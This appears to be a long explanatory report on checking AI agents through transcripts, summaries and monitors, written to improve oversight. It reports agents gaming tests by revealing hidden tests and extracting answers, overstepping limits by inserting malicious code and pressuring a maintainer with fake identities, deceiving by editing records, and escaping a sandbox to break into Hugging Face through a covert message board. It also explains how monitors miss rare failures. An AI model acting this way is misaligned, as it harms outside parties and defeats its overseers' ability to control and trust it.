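Unchecked answers are a less dramatic problem but may matter more to users. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to look things up on the web, GPT-5 flagged a broken instruction in 45% of the successful runs, using a rubric about answers that the agent hadn't fully checked. One agent found the closest bar and said it had wheelchair access without looking at any source. Such answers are sometimes right, and the grader then records a success.

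Other transcripts showed mistakes that would be expensive outside a test. TAU-bench simulates an airline's customer service. In one run, the customer had a budget of $1,000 and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. In another, GPT-5 forgot to charge $50 for a bag. Each would count as at most one failure in the score, although customers would care much more about the first.

The same inspection revealed that the agent software in TAU-bench's official repository included tasks from the test among the few worked examples it gave the model. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on these runs and had to throw out the scores. The payment mistakes come from the same runs but probably still deserve attention, because seeing test tasks in advance should have made the agents perform better.

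Obstacles in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, appeared in 40–56% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, but those runs might have failed anyway. To find out, researchers would have to remove the obstacle and restart each run from the point of failure, which Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to do. They also found that CORE-Bench agents succeeded in 29% of runs in which they recovered from a failed search for a file, compared with 10% of other runs. Recovering may help agents succeed, or agents may recover more often on easier tasks.

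### One model with three time horizons

When researchers find cheating in transcripts, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

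METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

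| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none published |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work.

A simplified example helps explain the spread. Suppose a model attempts 20 four-hour tasks and 20 sixteen-hour tasks. It honestly passes 18 of the shorter tasks and fails two, while on the longer ones it honestly passes eight, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate on the shorter tasks is 90% however cheating is counted. On the longer ones, it is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

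METR fits a curve to results from many tasks, but a straight line is enough here. Suppose each fourfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points. The line then crosses 50% at about 12 hours if cheating counts as failure, 22 hours if the cheated runs are left out, and 64 hours if cheating counts as success. The scoring of six runs out of 40 can therefore change the horizon by a factor of about five. The 22-hour and 64-hour figures also depend on the trend continuing beyond the longest task in the example.

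Discarding the cheated runs makes the estimate too high if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because most of those runs would have been failures. Counting them all as failures makes it too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

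Other models cheat too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its Frontier Risk Report from May, says that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on long tasks. At that rate, an agent that seemed to pass 50 of 100 such tasks would have passed 42 honestly, or fewer if some cheating went undetected.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

An agent can also do harm outside the test without changing its score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described such a case in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

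In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged Mythos 5 in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

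AISI first noticed the problem on July 28, when network telemetry alerted its security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then checked all 122 runs with automated transcript scanning and expert review, and found that the behaviour had started on July 25.

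This is a good argument for using both kinds of record. The traffic alert showed staff where to look, but they needed the transcripts to see what the agent was trying to do. The transcripts alone hadn't prompted anyone to act for three days. An agent that deceived people without using Tor might not have set off the alert. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed and adding monitoring that can block such actions during a run.

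The review also found a fault in the test. In some runs, misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood their actions were affecting real people.

### Failed runs that expose a faulty test

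SWE-bench Verified was long a standard benchmark for coding agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests its fix must pass. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One report described a single fault in a mathematical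 function, but the tests checked fixes for three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, the highest score anyone could honestly get would be 83.6%, not much above the best published score.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one problem, the model recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. It had apparently seen information about the fix during training. OpenAI then found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for at least some problems. So besides failing some correct solutions,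 the benchmark was counting some remembered answers as successes.

The audit is more believable because OpenAI helped create this version of the benchmark. But an audit of failures can't find tests that are too lenient, because a test that accepts a wrong fix produces a pass. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

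### Why a striking transcript can mislead

People tend to remember and publish the strangest transcripts, which say very little about how often something happens. The abstract of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper mentions agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models and datasets.) The examples in the appendix are less damning:

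- Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for files about the dog genome and clicked on a result that turned out to be part of a benchmark. It noted that this wasn't the answer and searched again.
- In another run, the same model found a benchmark's answer to its question about a restaurant and then set out to confirm it elsewhere.
- GPT-4.1 came across an answer in a summary of a research paper and decided not to use it.

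Among 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues counted only eight cases in which an agent found a stored answer. All eight were on AssistantBench, and in some of them the agent acted honestly.

Transcripts that show little misbehavior can also mislead. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

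Reviewers also disagree about what they see. Three experts independently examined every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but the later audit found 82 faulty ones. An overly narrow test is much easier to notice after several correct solutions have failed it, so the experts weren't necessarily careless.

Using a language model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. Dubois and colleagues list several open questions, including how much a model's reliability falls on long transcripts and how much its labels change when it reads the same logs twice. Pilditch and colleagues warn that researchers using model-assisted analysis can make many choices that affect the result. They call their own findings from one long run descriptive and don't claim to have shown that the labels are valid.

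### From one transcript to a rate

Suppose a reviewer at the company with the fleet of AI agents finds a transcript in which the agent claims to have tested a repair but ran no test. To find out how often this happens, the company first has to define it, for example as "the final message claims a test that doesn't appear in the transcript". The definition should settle borderline cases, such as a test that started but crashed. The company also has to check that its transcripts record every command, because otherwise the agent could have run a test that the transcript doesn't show.

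A poorly defined flag can create a misleading result. On AssistantBench, failed runs were 24.5 times as likely as successful ones to be flagged for an obstacle in the test environment. But under the rubric, a run could get this flag only if the agent never gave a final answer, which ruled out almost any successful run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends reading transcripts to narrow a general question into specific conditions, then having people check the rubric on transcripts set aside for that purpose. Otherwise, researchers may end up with a rule that fits only the examples they used to write it.

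Next, two reviewers independently label the same 200 randomly chosen transcripts. Suppose the first flags 18, the second flags 16, and 12 of these are the same. They agree on 190 transcripts, or 95%. This sounds excellent, but they would agree on most transcripts anyway because both rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.95, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both reviewers flagged transcripts at random, each at their usual rate. That is 0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.92, or about 0.84, so κ is about 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers agreed on only 12 of the 22 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, so they should probably discuss the other ten and improve the definition.

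If they settle on 15 real cases, the estimated rate is 7.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.6% to 12%, or 460 to 1,200 of the day's 10,000 runs. That range is narrow enough to show that the problem is common, but too wide to detect a small improvement after an update.

A language model could label all 10,000 runs, but people would still have to check samples of both the flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose it flags 900 runs and reviewers confirm 40 of a random 50. That 80% precision suggests 720 real cases among the flagged runs. If the reviewers also read 200 of the 9,100 unflagged runs and find two cases, the model probably missed about 91, for a total of about 811. But the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 325.

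Kapoor and colleagues checked only the flagged runs, because looking for missed cases in long transcripts takes much more work. Precision was 87% for the AssistantBench rubric on broken instructions, 94% for a similar TAU-bench rubric, and 100% for a CORE-Bench rubric. The 100% figure comes from 31 transcripts, so by the rule of three, up to about 10% of that rubric's flags could still be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed closely on the AssistantBench rubric (kappa of 0.82), but two models can make the same mistakes.

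If the 87% rate also holds for successful runs, about 39% of them contain a real violation, compared with the 45% that were flagged. Missed violations would raise the 39% by an unknown amount.

Finally, the failure rate should count runs rather than actions. AISI's 19 actions came from ten of the 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs went wrong, not 16%. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. They were connected, since one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

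The 8.2% also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs in 43 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35, and the other five models produced none in 44. Even the rate for Mythos 5, about 21%, applies only to a hard hacking task with open internet access and no cyber filters. METR says that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a rate from one test may not hold for the same model in another.

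## Can a language model summarise an agent's activity without losing the failure?

A model needs a definition of a behaviour to label it in transcripts. The company with the fleet of AI agents could instead have a model summarise every run, so that a supervisor might notice something nobody had defined. If each summary is 300 tokens long, a day's summaries would take about 150 hours to read, compared with 57,500 hours for the full transcripts. But the model has to omit most of each run, and it may omit the borrowed account.

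### How summaries of summaries reveal a click farm

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude models that could operate a computer. The company expected some misuse, such as spam and fraud, but also worried about harms that would show up only after release. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the monitoring system they built.

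Anthropic already had classifiers that scored one interaction at a time (a prompt and the model's reply). But a request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The single request looks the same in both cases. The new system works in stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used.
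2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms. The report cites representative interactions.
3. The instructions describe several tiers of harm with examples, and the model assigns one.
4. Staff use the tier to choose which reports to review, and check the cited interactions against the originals.

Suppose one account makes 300 requests in a day, and each summary mentions that Claude opened a page and clicked an advertisement. One summary looks harmless, but 300 together don't look like software testing. The summaries total about 90,000 tokens, which a model can read at once, while the originals might total 30 million.

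This works only if the first-stage summaries mention the advertisements. If they describe Claude as "testing a button", the second model can't recover what the button did. At 300 runs per report, the fleet would need 34 reports a day. If each report were 1,000 tokens long, a supervisor could read them all in under two hours, but each token would stand for about 34,000 tokens of transcript.

The instructions also tell the model to flag clearly harmful use that they don't describe. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the specification didn't explicitly mention. A classifier trained on known harms might well have missed these attempts. But this is only one example, and it is an easy one because almost anyone would find such purchases alarming. An agent's use of a borrowed account is harder to judge because agents often have a legitimate reason to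 switch accounts.

### What did the human raters check?

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the originals, in both internal tests and real use. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, counting "Mostly" or higher on a four-point scale as enough. These figures therefore allow for minor faults.

This is good evidence that the model seldom invents details or omits important ones when it summarises the kinds of interactions the staff sampled. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. Sumers and colleagues call the sample "diversified", but they give neither its size nor a separate figure for harmful cases.

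If the company's raters check 500 of the fleet's runs at random, there is a 61% chance that none involves a borrowed account. Even if the model never mentioned borrowed accounts, the completeness score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Anthropic's sample probably had a larger share of harmful cases because it included the internal tests, but we don't know how much larger.

For the second-stage reports, Anthropic's reviewers instead read the report first. They opened the original interactions only if they agreed that the report pointed to a possible violation, and then read those it cited and a random sample of others. Staff calculated the precision and recall of the harm ratings against the reviewers' judgements, and rewrote the instructions to improve both.

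That recall figure can't include harmful users whom nobody reviewed. Suppose reviewers find that 50 of the 80 accounts they examine broke the rules, and the harm rating had identified 45 of those 50. Recall appears to be 90%. If another 50 accounts broke the rules but went unreviewed because their reports looked innocent, the true recall is 45%.

Finding such accounts requires someone to read originals that the system rated harmless. Sumers and colleagues object that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. The privacy concern is serious, but the objection about scale applies only to reading everything. If none of 300 sampled accounts had broken the rules, the rate of rule-breaking among unflagged accounts would probably be below 1%.

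### How often do model-written summaries omit or invent things?

Reviewers can check a claim in a report by following its citation, but nothing in the report shows them what is missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that every statement in a summary can be correct even when the summary omits a decision or condition that changes the meaning.

Medical summaries give some idea of how common omissions are. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations have found omissions to be the most common fault when language models summarise patients' records. Their software learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, using summaries from before language models were in wide use. It lists similar sentences that a model's summary doesn't cover.

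Two clinicians reviewed its lists for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. The average counts an omission if either clinician confirmed it, which is lenient, but excludes any that the software failed to list. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 98%, because the raters there assessed only whether a summary was complete enough to judge harm, and such a summary can still lack several facts that a doctor needs.

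The fleet has no archive of expert summaries from which software could learn what matters. Software that learned from past summaries might also overlook a new kind of failure, because those summaries wouldn't mention it.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test summaries for one chosen fact at a time. In the fleet, an engineer could replace the second account's name in a transcript with other account names, leave the summary unchanged, and measure the probability a language model assigns to the summary given each version. The replacements should lower that probability if the summary mentions the second account, and make little difference otherwise. This could automate checks for known failures, but someone has to choose which fact to test first.

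Agents also summarise their own work. When a run grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent writes a handoff summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) measured how often these summaries contradict the record about permissions. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of readable summaries and an invented authorisation in 0.1–1.3%. They read only the summaries that a rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

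Those rates come from test scenarios and may not apply elsewhere. But if they did, and each of the fleet's runs had one handoff, between 10 and 130 runs a day would continue with a permission that nobody gave. An invented permission could do more damage than an error in a supervisor's report, because the agent may act on it. The paper cites OpenAI's description of an agent that followed restrictions its predecessor had made up. The company should save the text that each handoff summary replaces, or it won't be able to tell a real permission from an invented one.

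### Why Clio removes rare behaviour

A report on one user can't reveal a click farm that spreads its requests over 300 accounts. Another Anthropic tool, Clio, looks for patterns across many users. A small model describes each conversation in at most two sentences, clustering software groups similar descriptions, and a larger model names each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

They estimate that this costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each. The fleet's transcripts are much longer, but reading a day's runs would cost only about $290 at the price they give for the small model ($0.25 per million tokens).

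Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also used Clio to check the company's classifiers, comparing how often they flagged each group of conversations with a model's rating of how harmful the group was. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged job-application advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

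Clio is much worse at finding rare behaviour, partly by design. In ordinary research use, it discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, because a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, Clio would discard the ten borrowed-account runs even if it put exactly those ten in one group. Five days of data would contain about 50 such runs, but if they all came from one customer, Clio would still discard the group for having too few accounts.

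These measures seem to protect privacy. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. *Urania* (2025) offers a stronger, mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect the output, so it also prevents a single disastrous run from standing out.

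Anthropic doesn't apply the minimums when it uses Clio for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. But rare cases can still get lost when the model names a group. The model sees 50 descriptions chosen at random from the group, and its instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of them rather than one or two. If the ten borrowed-account runs were in a group of 1,000 runs with permission errors, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was among the 50, and even then a name that followed the instructions wouldn't mention it.

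Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for tasks such as finding a single example of extreme misuse. Their accuracy tests, which used artificial conversations, don't cover rare behaviour either. Clio chose the right topic for 94% of conversations on 20 ordinary topics and 84% of those on 18 harmful topics. But each topic had about 1,000 conversations, so the tests couldn't show how Clio handles a topic with only ten.

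In another test, people compared 200 real conversations with their summaries. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the 100 conversations chosen at random and 98% of the 100 that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. Their main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is encouraging, but the flagged conversations contained only harms obvious enough for an automated tool to catch.

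### When nobody can read the originals

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and used it to give outsiders limited access. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic has also published a privacy-preserving study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent.

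A badly worded question can produce misleading groups of conversations, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset they could read. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading groups for conversations with Claude, which were of different kinds.

A summary can overreport failures as well as omit them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. A correct answer without caveats may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also notes that Clio's published accuracy figures cover descriptions of topics, not judgements of how the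 model behaved. Supervisors of agents mostly need judgements of behaviour.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will make rare behaviour even harder for outsiders to see. It is doing so because privacy testers linked one group to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. It also merges some groups that are too small, which can produce descriptions that combine unrelated activities.

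### Asking every transcript the same question

A scanner avoids some of these omissions by answering one question about each full transcript, such as "Did the agent use an account other than the one it was given?" It doesn't have to fit everything important into a few hundred tokens, but somebody has to think of the question.

Docent, the tool from the research organisation Transluce that Kapoor and colleagues used on their agent benchmarks, can summarise, group and search transcripts, according to *Welcome to Docent*. In one of Transluce's examples, a model checks each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups the attempts by cause. Because the model reads each whole transcript with a specific question before the grouping, this method is less likely than a general summary to lose the relevant detail early.

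NIST reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, in close collaboration with Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can detect refusals and misconfigured test environments, among other things, using either a language model or a text pattern.

The tool can split transcripts that are too long for a model to read at once, which creates another way to lose a failure. An agent might find a password in one part and use it 50,000 tokens later, and a model that reads the parts separately might not flag either step as suspicious.

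The AI Security Institute advises researchers to check a subset of a scanner's results against the truth. One person can check whether an agent produced valid code, but a judgement about harm may need several people. Kapoor and colleagues found that Docent had high precision, but they checked only the flagged runs, so their result doesn't show whether scanners lose fewer failures than summaries do.

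The company could use summaries to discover the first borrowed account and a scanner to count the rest. At the 2024 price, each new question would cost about $290 more per day of transcripts, or less if the company asked several at once.

### When the reasoning is already a summary

Even a company that keeps every transcript may have only a summary of its agents' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI show customers a condensed version, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares these summaries with the hidden reasoning, which researchers obtained through a security weakness. On programming-contest problems, Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

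That ratio doesn't prove that anything important is missing, since models' reasoning can be repetitive. In a smaller but more informative comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 maths-competition problems. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%.

An early answer might be a lucky guess, or the model might remember the problem from its training. A summary that presented only an orderly derivation would hide both possibilities. OpenAI realised that GPT-5.2 had seen information about a SWE-bench fix partly because its auditors could read the model's reasoning. An outside tester with only a summary would have been less likely to notice.

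The fleet's transcripts would still show the commands, so the company could see that the agent had used the borrowed account, but it might not be able to tell whether the agent had believed this was allowed.

### Planting failures to measure what gets lost

Anthropic has already tested one part of Clio, the model that screens group descriptions for private information, by planting fictional private details in clean descriptions. The model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 examples, clean and altered combined.

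The company could test its summaries in a similar way:

1. Choose several types of failure and have agents carry out each one 100 times on a test server, so that the commands, outputs and timings are consistent.
2. Vary the length of the runs, the point where the failure occurs, and whether the agent mentions it.
3. Produce a matching run without the failure for each one, to measure false alarms.
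4. Mix a few of these runs into each batch of ordinary ones and send them through the usual pipeline.
5. Record whether each failure appears in the run's summary and in the report, and whether the monitor sends it to a reviewer.

These invented results show why the company should report each type separately:

| Planted failure (100 runs each) | In the run's summary | In the report | Sent to a reviewer |
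|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a customer's database | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Agent borrows an account and mentions it | 90 | 65 | 50 |
| Agent borrows an account without mentioning it | 45 | 15 | 8 |
| Agent claims a test that it never ran | 30 | 10 | 5 |

Overall recall is 40%. If 85% of the planted failures were deleted databases and each of the other types made up 5%, the same monitor's recall would be 86%. A single recall figure therefore depends heavily on how many easy cases the testers include.

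The columns also help engineers decide what to fix. When an agent mentions the borrowed account, most of the loss comes after the first summary, so engineers should start with the later stages. When the agent doesn't mention it, the first summary already misses more than half the cases. If the log records every account the agent used, ordinary software could add that list to each summary, so the model would no longer decide whether to include it.

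A hundred runs of each type are enough to reveal large gaps. A monitor that caught all 100 could still miss up to about 3% of such failures, and one that caught all 20 in a smaller test could miss up to about 14%. The matching runs matter too, because a monitor that flags every permission error would catch many borrowed accounts but give reviewers too much to read.

Planted failures may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of their artificial harmful conversations were poor because the model that wrote them was evasive. The company should therefore add real failures to the test as it finds them, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

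The company can't plant failures it hasn't imagined, but it can get a rough idea of how well the monitor would detect them. It could remove one type of failure, such as borrowed accounts, from the monitor's description of harms and count how many of the 100 the monitor still flags. Anthropic's explosives example shows that an open-ended instruction can work, and this test would show how often it works for failures the company already knows about.

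## Why did the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion not stop it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting site. Nobody had staged the break-in. When OpenAI reviewed its records afterwards, it found signs of trouble from as early as May.

The main account is a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to cut the test off from the internet. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, and they learned to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they entered Hugging Face's systems, gained administrator access to a group of its servers, and downloaded four private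 code repositories. OpenAI says the intrusion didn't affect its own customers' data.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

| Date | What the records showed | Who saw it | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network | On-call responders, after an alarm | Agents had made themselves administrators of the package server the day before |
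| July 5 | The agents' control of the package server | Incident responders, after the server failed | The importance of the agents' messages to each other |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI staff, who contacted Hugging Face as a customer | The intruders were OpenAI's own agents |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server | Responders, after an alarm | Any link to Hugging Face |
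| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders, then Hugging Face | Nothing: this made the link |

The observation in May is the least documented. Agents had been leaving notes for each other on the server since May 12, when one asked for a missing file, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both around that time, but does not say what the team did next. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw the escape in late May and let the evaluation run, but in OpenAI's own account, the decision to let a run continue came a month later.

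The alarm on June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion, because the responders largely worked out what was happening. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and found them using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning a network may have looked like ordinary behaviour in a hacking test. The agents kept their administrator rights for almost nine days.

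The next alarm came only after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable, so quieter agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. This time the responders found the unauthorised accounts. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

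On July 6, within 12 hours of coming online, the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, presumably by agents. An attempt succeeded just after midnight on July 8, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. Three blocked attempts are easy to overlook, but they were a sign that closing one route hadn't changed what the agents were trying to do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives a partial explanation. The company at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to unintended methods to solve hard tasks. Fixing the security flaw is the right response to an ordinary break-in, but here the agents' behaviour remained after the repair. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model and found that serious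 cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on.

OpenAI also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Reviewers would probably have found the board sooner if they had sampled more heavily from runs on unsolved tasks.

No alarm at OpenAI drew attention to the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, although its own servers held transcripts and messages about the attack. An alarm on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own systems. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders didn't remove the agents' accounts until the early hours of July 20.

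The link to Hugging Face came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before it goes ahead. The July tests ran without this mode. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later applied it to some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

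This is believable, because the agents often discussed their actions quite openly. But OpenAI chose the runs after it knew what had happened in them, and it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a lot in a hacking test, where the assigned work looks dangerous too. OpenAI says its filters for customers' cyber requests would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. If an alarm goes off throughout a test, responders can't use it to identify which agents have gone beyond the test. A flag also has to lead someone to stop the run, which didn't happen on June 27.

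### Reading 1.2 million entries in six days

OpenAI let outsiders examine the records of the attack itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during three two-day visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the researchers identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person reading at the speed assumed earlier would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. They instead used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided free.

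The researchers ran 12 searches, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. In each search, a model read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The researchers read selected passages, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the searches, the researchers had little time to read the results of the final version.

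The searches suggest that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, but it found between three and six that briefly considered it.

The outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already thought their tasks were impossible, so stolen solutions would have been little use to them.

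### How 100 messages tested the data

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers compared the transcripts with the message board, since every message should also appear as an action in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 random messages, excluding files, and looked for the writers in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the writers of only three.

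OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. By that estimate, people who knew the incident well had selected transcripts that left out most of it. The increase from three to six also shows that the result depends on the quality of the search, because a failed search looks the same as a missing transcript.

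For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that produced each one. If the first search failed, the agent tried other methods.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
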